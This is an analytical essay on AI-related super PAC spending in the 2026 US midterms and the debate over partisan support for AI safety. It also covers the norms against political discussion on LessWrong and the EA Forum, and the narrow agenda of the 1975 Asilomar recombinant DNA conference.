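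Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, notes that the two main networks' television and digital advertising largely avoided AI. For example, a Leading the Future advertisement called Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026). Advertisements like this may influence politicians, who know who paid for them, but they do little to tell voters which party supports AI regulation. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, however, campaigned openly on AI.

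### What the networks spent

Gage puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million supporting stronger regulation. Her figures come from Transformer's tracker of election filings. Other counts cover different groups and periods.

| Source | What the count covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| WYSU | Leading the Future's network, up to June | $23.5 million |
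| Sledge | Both main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| Curi | Both main networks, nearly 50 races, up to the eve of the election | over $50 million |
| Stan | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Gage | All AI-focused super PACs, up to 6 November | $72.3 million |

Gage's total is close enough to Stan's to suggest that it is roughly right, but her figure for the industry is probably too low. Leading the Future had spent $23.5 million by June, according to federal filings tallied by the research group OpenSecrets, and Stan reports that it spent about another $10 million in the general election. That is at least $33.5 million for one network, while Gage counts $27.9 million for the whole industry. Correcting her industry figure would also remove most of the difference between her total and Stan's.

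Spending estimates differ for the South Carolina Senate race, for example. Gage puts spending by Leading the Future's network on the Republican, Darline Graham, at $3.2 million based on filings and $4.8 million based on press reports. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million. Such differences can arise because super PACs file reports at different times and trackers must decide which groups and payments to include.

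On any of these counts, the groups that wanted stronger regulation spent more than the industry's groups. The pro-regulation side included Anthropic, itself an AI company, and many people who work on AI. Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It spent far less than that on congressional races and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, so the fundraising total was a poor guide to what it spent on the campaign.

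AI money was also small by the standards of the election. Curi reports that Elon Musk gave more than $400 million, about five times as much as all the AI super PACs spent.

### What happened to their candidates

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's main AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's combined figure is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's network defeated Bores, but the nomination still went to a supporter of regulation, and Public First had spent roughly a third of the money on its side of the debate.

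Both networks were more cautious after that. A few days before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats, where a donor can claim a victory that its money did not cause. All three candidates it supported in competitive races lost. They were Aaron Flint in Montana, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Graham in South Carolina, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline".

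Public First's results differed by party. Gage lists four Democrats from its side who won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener. Of the five Republicans she lists, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. One of the losers, Rhett Marques of Alabama, had received $960,000 from the network in his primary and was running in a district his party had redrawn in its favour.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together appeared to do best. Gage credits them with "11 for 11" because every candidate they targeted in the general election lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. Husted lost despite more than $64 million from cryptocurrency groups, which makes it difficult to believe that two AI groups decided the result.

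### Why a Democratic year hides the effect of the money

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and Gage adds that they gained more than 40 House seats. In such a year, almost any group that opposes Republicans will have a good record. Suppose that a Republican would normally win by 4 points, the national mood moves the margin 6 points towards Democrats, and advertisements about AI move it 1 more. The Republican loses by 3 points, and the group that paid for the advertisements counts a victory, even though the Republican would have lost by 2 points without them.

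The same problem affects the networks that lost. If Leading the Future's advertisements raised Graham's vote by a point, nobody could tell from her loss. Public First offers a slightly better comparison, because it supported candidates in both parties for the same cause. Nearly all the Democrats won and nearly all the Republicans lost, so party probably made more difference than the cause or the money. But Public First did not choose its races at random, and five Republicans and four Democrats are too few for a precise estimate.

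AI mattered to many voters. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis which found that Democrats had aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races.

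The vote was not mainly about catastrophic risk. Someone may oppose a data centre because of electricity prices, noise or the loss of farmland, and still think warnings about superintelligence are nonsense. The exit poll did not separate these concerns. The data centre fights brought the AI safety community potential allies, along with a local dispute it had not started. Advocates disagree about whether the community should take up causes beyond its own.

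The Senate race in Michigan is another poor test of AI safety as an election issue, because voters could choose a candidate who was worried about AI in either party. The winner, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, wanted to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for AI. His opponent, Rogers, had said in September that AI development must slow down. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favours AI, nevertheless spent just over $1 million supporting Rogers, which suggests that it cared about more than his statement on slowing down.

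### Whether partisan support harms the cause

After the election, the AI safety community had to decide how to respond to the Democrats' new interest in its field. Some members feared that partisan organisations would turn Republicans against AI safety, or that the funders of such organisations would lose the trust of the right. Effective altruists have long preferred to stay out of party politics, partly because they will have to work with whoever wins.

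Some evidence supports this fear. Strong partisans' opinions on climate change began to diverge after a Democratic administration campaigned for a treaty, and experiments have found that one party's support for a policy can make the other party's voters like it less. Opponents of AI regulation already try to use this effect. White describes an advertisement in Kansas in which Alliance for a Better Future warned that politicians such as Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate AI "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost, but the advertisement may still have led some voters to associate AI regulation with politicians they dislike.

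garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a LessWrong post of 30 November, argues that this fear is mistaken for an issue as popular and prominent as AI safety has become. When a partisan politician takes up a popular cause, the politician looks better and the cause looks no worse. The post points out that Trump retreated on tariffs and on his deployment in Minneapolis, both of which were unpopular, despite fierce partisan criticism. Similarly, Republican attacks on President Biden's border policy did not make him want a looser border. When Sanders opposed cameras made by Flock, a company that sells licence-plate readers, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed.

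The post's practical argument is that Trump may be the only person who can order a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and garrison thinks he will do so only under heavy political pressure. Creating that pressure requires people with large audiences to talk about the danger, and many of the largest audiences belong to partisans. The post also recommends funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk. garrison doubts that they would refuse money from a donor who also supports the left, unless the donor was as famous a partisan as George Soros or Charles Koch.

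The two sides agree that Republican support is valuable. They disagree about whether open Democratic support makes it harder to get, partly because they are predicting different things. One side cites the tariff and Minneapolis examples, in which a politician abandoned an unpopular policy. The other worries about what Republican voters and legislators will come to believe over several years. Partisan criticism could force Trump to make a concession in 2027 and still leave AI regulation a Democratic cause by 2032.

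The examples are also few and favourable, and the people who praised Sanders on social media were those who chose to reply. Popular issues can still become partisan. Most Americans already believed that the world was warming when strong partisans began to divide over it. In 2026, independent safety standards had very broad support, but people were split on a slowdown that might let other countries move ahead. The argument is therefore more convincing for testing requirements than for a pause. According to the post itself, it will be extremely hard to get Trump to do something he believes would hurt the stock market.

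Still, those who fear partisanship need to propose an alternative. A community can offer both parties equal help and one may still accept more of it. Trump had dismissed the warnings before any Democratic programme existed, and Public First tried to support both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

### What evidence would decide between them

Researchers could test this disagreement by describing the same proposal, such as compulsory testing of advanced AI before release, to four groups of Republicans chosen at random. One group would read only the proposal, another would also learn that Sanders supports it, a third that Hawley does, and a fourth that both do. If garrison is right, Sanders's support should barely reduce agreement with a popular proposal. If the fear is right, agreement should fall clearly, and perhaps recover when Hawley's name appears too. The researchers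 should also test less popular proposals, such as a pause, because garrison's claim depends on the proposal being popular. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, they would need about 1,400 Republicans in each group, more than most national polls include in total.

An experiment of that kind measures a single exposure, so polls over time are needed as well. Most of the 2026 figures come from questions that pollsters worded differently, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. If the fear is correct, polls that repeat the same questions every few months should show Republican support for regulation falling as Democratic politicians become more prominent on the issue. A rise in both parties, like the one among local officials between 2022 and 2023, would favour garrison. If the gap widened only because Democrats became more worried, partisan support would have polarised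 the issue without losing it any Republican votes.

The new Congress may provide a higher-stakes test. Thune and Klobuchar began work on their testing bill before Democrats won control. If Republicans who favoured its contents in September vote against much the same text once Democrats are promoting it, that would be good evidence of a backlash, provided that neither the companies' position nor the technology has changed. If they vote for it and Trump signs it after months of partisan criticism, the case for accepting partisan allies will be much stronger.

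## Rules against discussing politics

People have to discuss particular presidents, senators and donors to judge an argument like garrison's. LessWrong, where garrison published it, discouraged this for many years. Members and moderators have argued about the rule in public, leaving a long record of how it worked, so the site is a good place to study what a technical safety community gains and loses by keeping political topics out.

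### What Yudkowsky advised

The norm grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), published two years before LessWrong opened. He argued that people reason badly about politics because our ancestors' political disputes were matters of life and death. Once people know which side they are on, he wrote, they treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument for their side and attacking every argument against it, even if they weigh evidence carefully in their working lives.

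Yudkowsky's advice was much narrower than his title. He asked people making a point about science or reasoning to avoid examples from contemporary politics where they could. He complained about a standard puzzle in AI: all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so is he a pacifist? The puzzle is about how a program should handle conflicting rules, and any two would do. He asked why anyone would pick a pair that distracted readers and made Republican students feel unwelcome. If the point was itself political, he suggested using Louis XVI and the French Revolution.

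Yudkowsky wrote that he was not telling people to be apolitical, and he called politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality". He thought people should feel free to write about attempts to ban evolution from schools, but without blaming the whole Republican Party, because some readers might be Republicans who blamed a few rogues. He asked for this restraint even from writers who believed the party was at fault. This is the most debatable part of the essay, because he was asking them to omit, for the good of the group, something they thought was true.

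In January 2021 a LessWrong moderator reposted the essay under a new title about avoiding unnecessarily political examples. The moderator thought many people had remembered only the slogan in the original title, some had taken it to mean that politics was bad, and the site had ended up with a vague norm against politics in general. One commenter added that the slogan was socially useful because telling newcomers that politics kills everyone's mind is more polite than telling them that they, in particular, reason too badly to discuss it. The commenter suspected that this politeness had made members pay less attention to who could reason well about politics.

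### How moderators applied the norm

When LessWrong relaunched in 2017, its *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* asked members to keep "hot-button political issues" on the front page to a minimum, along with talk about the community itself and news of passing interest. Threats, harassment and spam were banned everywhere, but members could otherwise write about whatever they liked on their personal blogs on the site. The moderators were mainly concerned that political topics would crowd out other discussion, because they spread quickly, make people emotional and often start from a news item that nobody will care about in a few years. The moderators admitted that the boundary was unclear and asked members not to agonise over it.

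In *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, a moderator later explained that the division was meant to give readers one clearly marked place where they would not run into political or internal disputes. The moderator compared the front page to an academic journal and contrasted it with a Facebook wall where interesting discussion sat next to tribal conflict.

In January 2020 the moderators tightened the rule for the US presidential election. *Mod Notice about Election Discussion* warned that they might hide election posts from the home page, the list of all posts and the feed of recent comments. Members could still publish such posts on their blogs, and subscribers would still see them. Unlike the 2017 guidelines, the notice argued that political discussion changes who joins and who leaves. People who care only about rationality attract others who care 80% about rationality and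 20% about politics. If those newcomers start discussing politics with one another, they attract people who care 60% about rationality and 40% about politics, and so on. Meanwhile, members who dislike politics, or who fear for their reputations, gradually leave. If this is right, a forum can't easily settle at a moderate amount of politics, because each increase makes another more likely.

It is unclear whether LessWrong had ever been in such danger. The notice compared election politics to a swarm of locusts, but one member who had not seen the earlier swarms searched for traces of the 2016 one and found little. Another remembered only occasional, isolated cases. Participants also disagreed about whether the site had banned election posts in 2016 or members had held back on their own. One person asked for a public list of hidden posts, which was sensible because the forum would be expected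 to look quiet whether moderators had hidden many election posts or there had been few to hide.

The pandemic was a harder test. The moderators encouraged posts about the coronavirus in March 2020, largely stopped putting them on the front page in May, and from December made an exception for weekly updates by Zvi Mowshowitz, a long-time member. His posts were popular and informative, but they also insulted New York's mayor and said, in Latin, that the World Health Organization must be destroyed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, agreed that the updates broke the guidelines but thought readers needed basic guidance in an emergency. One member objected that the rules now seemed to apply to everyone except "gold-star club members", while more measured posts about the pandemic stayed off the front page.

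The exception was probably worth making because readers' health was at stake. But moderators who decide which political writing is important enough to promote are making political judgements, and readers may reasonably take the promotion as endorsement. Some moderators preferred to judge posts by whether they would still matter in ten years. Another agreed that this was a purer principle but thought "avoid politics" was too important in practice to give up.

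By 2026 the rule was looser. According to an administrator, the site had stopped discouraging discussion of US politics in general four or five years earlier, as politics became more relevant to what many members were trying to do. Political posts still stay off the front page unless their authors make a serious effort to keep them timeless and nonpartisan. One member thought readers shouldn't be able to tell which party an administrator preferred. The administrator disagreed, saying it was better for people to be open about their views and try hard to be fair.

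The EA Forum's moderators adopted much the same division and kept the right to make exceptions. In *Politics on the EA Forum* they joked that they would allow a front-page post on how to stop the "Destroy Human Civilization" party if it led the polls in a nuclear-armed country. A commenter pointed out that the policy depended on a post's connection to the movement's main causes, but nobody had published an official list of them. Another commenter, in *Politics and the EA Forum*, preferred to leave most decisions to readers' votes, arguing that moderators can't consistently identify the subjects people can't discuss rationally.

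Readers can be stricter than moderators, though. During the 2020 campaign, a member posted about ways to support the Democrats. Within twelve hours readers had downvoted the post almost to zero, and the author took it down. The moderators' policy would have let it stay on a personal blog.

### The exchange of 2019

Dai's case against LessWrong's norm began when Dai asked why a post was attracting downvotes. A member replied that such conversations should be held at a more abstract level, where nobody had to mention, for example, a belief about social justice. In *Against premature abstraction of political issues*, Dai answered that the right general description of a dispute is hard to find, and that a group can look for it together only if everyone can see the dispute.

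The example was a 2009 dispute in which some members found comments on the site offensive and others couldn't understand why. Three experienced members tried to explain in general terms what was going on before Dai tried as well. Dai argued that the group could not have improved on the first explanation if only a few people had been able to see the comments.

A commenter described the same problem in disputes between organisations in the community. In the commenter's example, Alice disagrees with Bob, decides that he doesn't understand some general principle, and writes a long post about it. The post is useful and the principle is sound, but the two usually turn out to have disagreed about something else. The commenter then noticed that this comment had the same problem, because it described a general pattern without naming a case.

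Dai also worried that people would build abstract arguments to support a view they hadn't stated. Everyone would then argue about a weak general claim that was never the reason for the view, which can happen even if the view is correct. Dai wrote that most people think hidden agendas are bad, and that a rule allowing only abstract discussion encourages them.

Evan Hubinger was the member who wanted to keep AI safety free of other political associations. He was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Dai asked him how much slower AI safety research would be if people could discuss it only in person. Hubinger replied that it would be a good deal slower, but that politics was different. He thought online political discussion almost always turned into arguments meant to persuade, which are bad at finding the truth. He suspected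 that moving political discussion offline would improve it.

The two also disagreed about the effects of the 2009 row. Hubinger thought it had probably tainted AI safety by associating it with political drama. Dai accepted that it had been a distraction and might have done such damage, but thought it had prevented later fights by teaching members how people give and take offence. Neither could check, because Dai would have needed to know how many rows had been prevented and Hubinger how many people had stayed away.

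Others doubted that a forum was the right place to learn politics. One suggested working for a party, a member of parliament or a national campaign for a few months. Dai replied that people who have watched politics still need help to make sense of it, and that people in political organisations mostly lacked the background for this, such as game theory. That is a weak reason to insist on LessWrong in particular, since political scientists use game theory too. Dai also worried that lessons learned in private would not reach enough people, which is a better reason.

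Several participants looked for a compromise between a ban and open debate. Dai suggested showing political posts only to logged-in members with enough karma, the site's score for well-received contributions. Another member, who opposed any political discussion on LessWrong, proposed a separate site with its own domain and usernames that outsiders couldn't easily trace, so that LessWrong could cut all ties if things went wrong.

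### The calculator that never shows 13

Zack Davis, another member, answered Hubinger in a post. He first argued that in the early 2000s, serious academics thought worrying about hostile machines was science fiction. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom had prioritized their reputations, he said, they would never have noticed the problem that Hubinger now wanted to protect from taint.

Davis's second point was an analogy about a society with such a horror of the number 13 that its engineers have to build calculators that never display it. An engineer who understands arithmetic can build an ordinary calculator and add one instruction to hide the answer 13. The censored calculator is therefore strictly harder to build than the ordinary one, and an engineer who doesn't yet understand arithmetic has little hope of building it. Davis thought it was similarly easier to create a community that reasons correctly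 than one that reasons correctly except where the Pope would object.

Probably the best reply in the discussion came from a commenter who described two ways to make a calculator that never displays 13. One is to build a normal calculator that shows an error message in place of 13, and the other is to invent a new mathematics in which 13 never comes up. The second would ruin the whole calculator, but the first is harmless to somebody who only needs cosines, which are never 13. A forum that declines to discuss taboo subjects is like the first calculator, because its members can think whatever they like but don't publish certain answers. If a taboo question turned out to be really important for AI, the community could consult widely and accept the damage for that one question.

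Davis replied that real problems have many steps. To work out (6 + 7) + 1, someone may first need the answer to 6 + 7, which the censored calculator won't give. It will still give the right answer to 6 + (7 + 1), although the two sums are equal. The commenter's calculator avoids this problem if one person does the whole sum on one machine, because the 13 stays inside it. It fails when people divide the work, because the second person needs to read the first person's result. Research communities divide work this way, with members reading one another's posts. The commenter knew academics who avoided the taboo in public and got everything right in private. Davis pointed out that this helps only the people they talk to in private.

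Another participant noticed that the error message depends on already understanding addition. Someone still trying to discover the rules could be badly misled if told that 6 + 7 is 15. AI researchers may need to know about human preferences and political behaviour, which nobody yet understands as well as arithmetic.

The analogy is more useful for sorting questions than for defending open debate. Which party should win an election is usually a final answer, and a forum loses little by not displaying it. Whether a government keeps its promises to independent regulators is an intermediate result that people working on AI policy need to reach other conclusions. An error message is also much better than a wrong number or a blank screen. Likewise, if a forum says openly that a question matters and that members should discuss it elsewhere, readers at least know that something is missing.

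The participants disagreed less than their metaphors suggested. Dai asked Davis whether he wanted political discussion on LessWrong with no regard for taint, and Davis said no. He was happy to send people to another forum and thought only the demand to go offline was unreasonable. Dai thought things would go badly if people in AI safety never learned politics, but also if LessWrong took it up so carelessly that the subject became toxic to anyone with a conventional career. Hubinger declined to argue further on the site because he didn't think such conversations worked online.

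### An example: trusting a government with AI oversight

Suppose that a government proposes an agency with the power to test advanced AI systems and stop their release. A technical safety community has to decide whether to support it. If the agency is independent and competent, it will prevent 10 units of harm. If the country's leader takes control of it and uses it against rivals, it will cause 20. With a probability p that the agency stays independent, the expected benefit is

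10p − 20(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is more than two thirds.

Suppose about 80% of such agencies in comparable countries have stayed independent. With p at 80%, the expected benefit is 8 − 4 = +4, and the community should support the proposal. But some members know that this leader has dismissed the heads of two similar agencies, and they put p at 50%. The expected benefit is then 5 − 10 = −5, so they would oppose it. A supporter of the government might point out that a court reversed one of the dismissals. If that raises p to 70%, the expected benefit is 7 − 6 = +1, and the proposal is just worth supporting.

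| Arrangement | What happens to the estimate | What the community gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | It stays at 80%, because nobody may mention the dismissals | A forum that people of any party can join | The facts on which the decision depends |
| Meta-level rule | Members discuss leaders who dismiss regulators in general | A principle they can reuse under other governments | Any check on whether the principle fits this leader |
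| Separate venue | It falls to 50%, and perhaps recovers if the leader's supporters join too | Frank discussion at some distance from the forum's name | Readers who never visit the venue |
| Open debate | It falls to 50% and then rises to 70% | Corrections from everyone who knows something | Possibly the members who would have supplied the next correction |

The meta-level rule works better here than Dai's argument would suggest, because a general discussion of dismissals might well lead a careful reader to look up this leader's record. But a hidden agenda would also do the most harm here. A member who already detests the leader could write a persuasive general post about dismissals, and the rule would stop anyone from mentioning the court's decision.

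Open debate gives the best estimate in this example only because a supporter of the government was still there to mention the court. If the discussion had driven such people away, the community would have stopped at 50% and opposed a proposal it should have supported. It would also have criticised the leader in public, which might have made it harder to work with the new agency. A separate venue has the same weakness if one side dominates it, and it also needs a way to share its conclusions with the main forum. For example, someone could post a short factual summary of the leader's record there, without discussing the next election.

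### The case for more political discussion

Some members of the AI safety and effective altruism communities have since argued that staying silent about politics harms these communities more than they realise. An EA Forum post of August 2025 gave the fullest list of harms. Its author thought the US government was probably the most important actor for any cause effective altruists care about. The author argued that because prominent people hardly mention politics in public, newcomers infer either that it doesn't matter or that the movement has missed something obvious. People who do hold political views hide them, so the public gets a less honest account of what they believe, and researchers don't publish political analysis, so nobody can build on it. The author also attributed the silence to funding, since many donors prefer nonpartisan charities or can give only to them.

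The author's main example of a bad forecast was the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The author wrote that its cuts were probably the biggest event in global health that decade and that they surprised most of the community. But they also surprised many people who regularly discuss politics, so this isn't good evidence that the norm was responsible. Comparing predictions that effective altruists and political analysts made before the cuts would be more convincing.

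Despite this, the author thought most of the community should stay nonpartisan, while a few people analysed politics openly and spoke only for themselves, some worked inside each party, and organisations at least discussed politics internally. The author admitted having no solution to effective altruists' lean towards one side. Another suggestion, which would take almost no effort, is for forums and conferences to say that people avoid politics there because the rules discourage it, not because it is unimportant.

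Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made a broader case in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. He divided the history of AI safety and effective altruism into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the main ideas. In the second, they founded organisations and raised money. In the third, which he thought had begun, their actions affected whole countries. A movement that shapes regulation can do enormous damage if it succeeds at the wrong thing, whereas a start-up that fails mostly harms its founders and investors.

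Ngo used environmentalism as a warning, saying it had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power. He asked the audience to take such claims at about 80% of their strength, but this one is more overstated than that, since more nuclear power would have done little to reduce emissions from cars or cattle. The risks he listed for AI safety are more plausible. Advocates might centralise control over AI, which would make a takeover easier, or write rules that hinder the safety techniques they want companies to use. He thought people could avoid such mistakes only by better understanding how societies change, and offered his own theory, in which technology makes talented people more powerful while bureaucracy slows everyone down.

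Ngo said that he was a long way outside his expertise and wanted people to tell him where he was being an idiot. The published transcript includes a note that his claim about the number of government employees was incorrect. Dai wanted political theories to be stated openly so that readers could correct them, and this is a small example. It also shows how rough such theories can be at first. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo reports that his political openness also lost him a job offer from an alignment organisation, which feared that his public views would deter other recruits.

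A habit of treating politics as a subject that sensible people avoid developed alongside the rules. Both arguments count more strongly against that habit than against the rules themselves. Neither shows that LessWrong or the EA Forum should put politics on its front page, since people can do political research at a think tank, publish it under their own names and link to it.

### Separate forums and mixed groups

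People who recommend a separate venue usually mention The Motte, a forum for political controversies whose members come from circles close to LessWrong. It began as a weekly thread in a Reddit forum for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. In February 2019 the blog's author, Scott Alexander, explained that he had asked the moderators to move the thread elsewhere because people were holding him responsible for the worst comments in it. His experience supports Hubinger's fear of taint, and suggests that a separate page doesn't do enough to protect a community's reputation if it keeps the community's name.

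The Motte has lasted, and now has its own website. In *Something Like A Sketch of A Rationalist-Adjacent Political Program*, a member tries to identify the policies that people from the LessWrong diaspora have in common, which is hard to imagine on LessWrong's front page in 2019. But The Motte's survival doesn't show that it is useful. One participant in the calculator discussion took a quick look at it and concluded that the rationalist community would have been no more wrong on any major issue without it. That was one person's impression within a year of the forum's opening. Still, anyone who thinks political discussion improves a community's judgement should be able to name a decision that The Motte improved, and Davis did not name one.

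The best evidence that people can work well across political lines comes from Wikipedia. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated editors' politics from how much they contributed to conservative and to liberal articles, and checked the estimates against editors' stated views in a survey. Teams with a balance of committed liberals and conservatives produced higher-quality articles than teams of like-minded people, most clearly on politics but also on science. On the articles' discussion pages, the balanced teams argued at greater length, but more constructively and with more focus on substance.

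Shi and colleagues found that politically balanced teams of editors produced better articles. This is evidence against the view that politics always makes people reason badly, since these editors had strong views and were writing about the subjects that divided them. But Shi and colleagues did not assign editors to teams at random. Important articles may attract both good editors and editors of every political persuasion, in which case the balance didn't cause all of the quality. Editors who can't stand arguing with opponents also leave, so the teams that survive do so partly because their members tolerate disagreement.

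Wikipedia's editors are also producing one article together, so they have to settle on wording that both sides can accept, whereas two people on LessWrong can each publish a post and go on disagreeing for years. Wikipedia requires editors to cite published sources and write from a neutral point of view, an ideal that Yudkowsky expressly declined to impose on his readers. The politically mixed teams invoked such policies more often than other teams. A community that wants the same benefit would probably do better to start a narrow joint task, such as a shared factual page on each government's record with regulators, than a general political thread.

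The benefit also depends on having both sides present. One LessWrong member worried that if one or two supporters of the "red team" left, the "blue team" would feel freer to criticise it, more of the red team would leave, and zealots would eventually drown out everyone else. If forums behave this way, limiting political posts might protect the mix of views that makes political discussion worthwhile. But the limit would only hide the loss of that mix if people on one side left anyway because they could tell what everyone else thought.

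Comparing LessWrong in the years before and after its policy change in the early 2020s could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could count how many established members stopped posting, how many new accounts wrote mainly about politics, and how often political posts drew factual corrections. The comparison would be rough, because the pandemic and ChatGPT also brought people to the site. A forum planning a similar change could learn more by showing political posts to a randomly chosen half of its members for six months, then checking which half lost more people.

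## Limiting the topics a community takes up

LessWrong's rule limits what members discuss in one place. A scope rule goes further by limiting which subjects a community, meeting or organisation will take up at all. An AI safety group with such a rule might campaign for testing advanced models but take no position on housing, abortion or the Middle East.

The argument for limiting topics is that each extra subject loses a group some supporters. Suppose that 100 people would back a group's main proposal, half of them on the left and half on the right. The group then takes five positions on unrelated subjects, all popular on the left, and each one drives away a fifth of its remaining supporters on the right. Only about 16 of those 50 people remain (50 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 16). The group has lost about a third of its supporters, and about three-quarters of the rest are on the left, so opponents can truthfully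 call it a left-wing group. New supporters on the left might replace those who left, but they would make the group more lopsided. Extra subjects also give members more to argue about, since people who agree about a dangerous virus may agree about little else.

The drawback of a scope rule is that other people may take up the subjects a community leaves out, with less knowledge or different aims, and the community then has little influence over what happens. Molecular biologists adopted a narrow scope in 1975, and historians have had fifty years to study the results.

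### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that might cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Bob Pollack, telephoned him in alarm. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes an evening that summer when Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily. About 80 people drank beer and argued until midnight about ethics and human engineering. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards, but he couldn't get a chance to speak. He dropped the experiment a few months later.

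By 1973 biologists could easily combine DNA from any two organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Worried scientists asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and it set up a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers to postpone experiments that added genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to bacteria, or that joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*; *Trust in Science*). According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, everyone observed the pause, although nobody could enforce it and some scientists thought it unnecessary.

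The pause allowed time for a conference, which met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar in California. AI researchers drew up their own principles at the same place in 2017. The Center for Genetics and Society puts attendance at the 1975 conference at about 150, mostly American scientists, with some company and government representatives and 16 journalists. A few lawyers also came. Berg seems to have chosen most of the scientists. Science for the People, a left-wing group that wanted the public to share in decisions about the research, sent an open letter but no delegate. One of its members said that inviting a single left-winger would have been a set-up.

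### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons. He called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that.

Grace collected the organisers' reasons. Berg said that participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and that it seemed better to focus on the immediate problem than on every ethical dilemma that future medical uses might raise. Baltimore thought human genetic engineering involved so many values and political motives that it would confuse the technical discussion. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) adds that the organisers feared alarmist reactions to talk of weapons, and said that the 1972 Biological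 Weapons Convention already covered the subject.

Not everyone accepted this. Just before the meeting, a working group had written that military uses were perhaps the greatest danger and called for a treaty to ban them. The organisers left the passage out of their draft statement. When a participant asked why, Baltimore said the meeting was split over whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg then proposed a sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment available at the time. It passed with few dissenters, probably because it didn't mention weapons.

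The historian Susan Wright gives a less flattering explanation in an email quoted in *Spineless again*, a post by the campaign group Biosafety Now. She argues that the conference was designed to support an earlier decision to let the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, develop voluntary controls. In her view, the organisers therefore had to exclude basic questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Her account is compatible with Berg's, because scientists would have left those questions out whether they wanted a quick technical agreement or wanted to stay in charge of their field.

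The organisers left out patents without announcing it. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent, which eventually earned about $255 million, on a method that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had invented. Both men had signed the letter of 1974, and *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) lists Cohen as a member of one of the conference's working groups. Berg learned of the application a few weeks before the meeting and kept quiet. As Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the news would have made scientists' offer to regulate themselves look like a way of getting rich quick.

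Berg's silence is harder to defend than Baltimore's announcement. Participants could object to leaving out weapons, and some did, but they couldn't object to an omission they didn't know about. A scope rule can be a good reason not to debate whether universities should patent biological methods. It is no reason to hide that people who were helping to write the safety rules stood to gain from a decision to resume research. (Cohen in fact voted against the final statement, so the money doesn't explain the result in any simple way.)

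### Whether the narrow agenda produced agreement

The organisers doubted that the conference would agree on anything and planned to present the recommendations as their own, without a vote. Participants insisted on voting and supported the recommendations overwhelmingly. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based largely on the conference. The guidelines sorted experiments by risk, required safer laboratories and the use of weakened bacteria for the more dangerous ones, and prohibited a few. They applied only to researchers with NIH funding, but companies followed them too. The NIH has since revised the guidelines nearly 30 times, relaxing most of them because the feared accidents didn't happen.

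Berg and Baltimore told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because they had restricted it to scientific issues. They were judging their own decision, but other cases fit their view. Grace notes that a similar process for stem-cell research failed, apparently because that dispute is not scientific. The evening in Sicily had no limits on topic and reached no conclusion, though nobody there was trying to reach one.

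The agreement had other causes besides the agenda. Most participants wanted to get back to their experiments. On the last evening, a law professor frightened them with a talk about the damages they might owe if someone was hurt. One speaker recalled to Michigan Public (2025) that lawyers also warned that if scientists didn't act, less informed and less sympathetic people would. The field was also small, and its main funder could enforce the rules.

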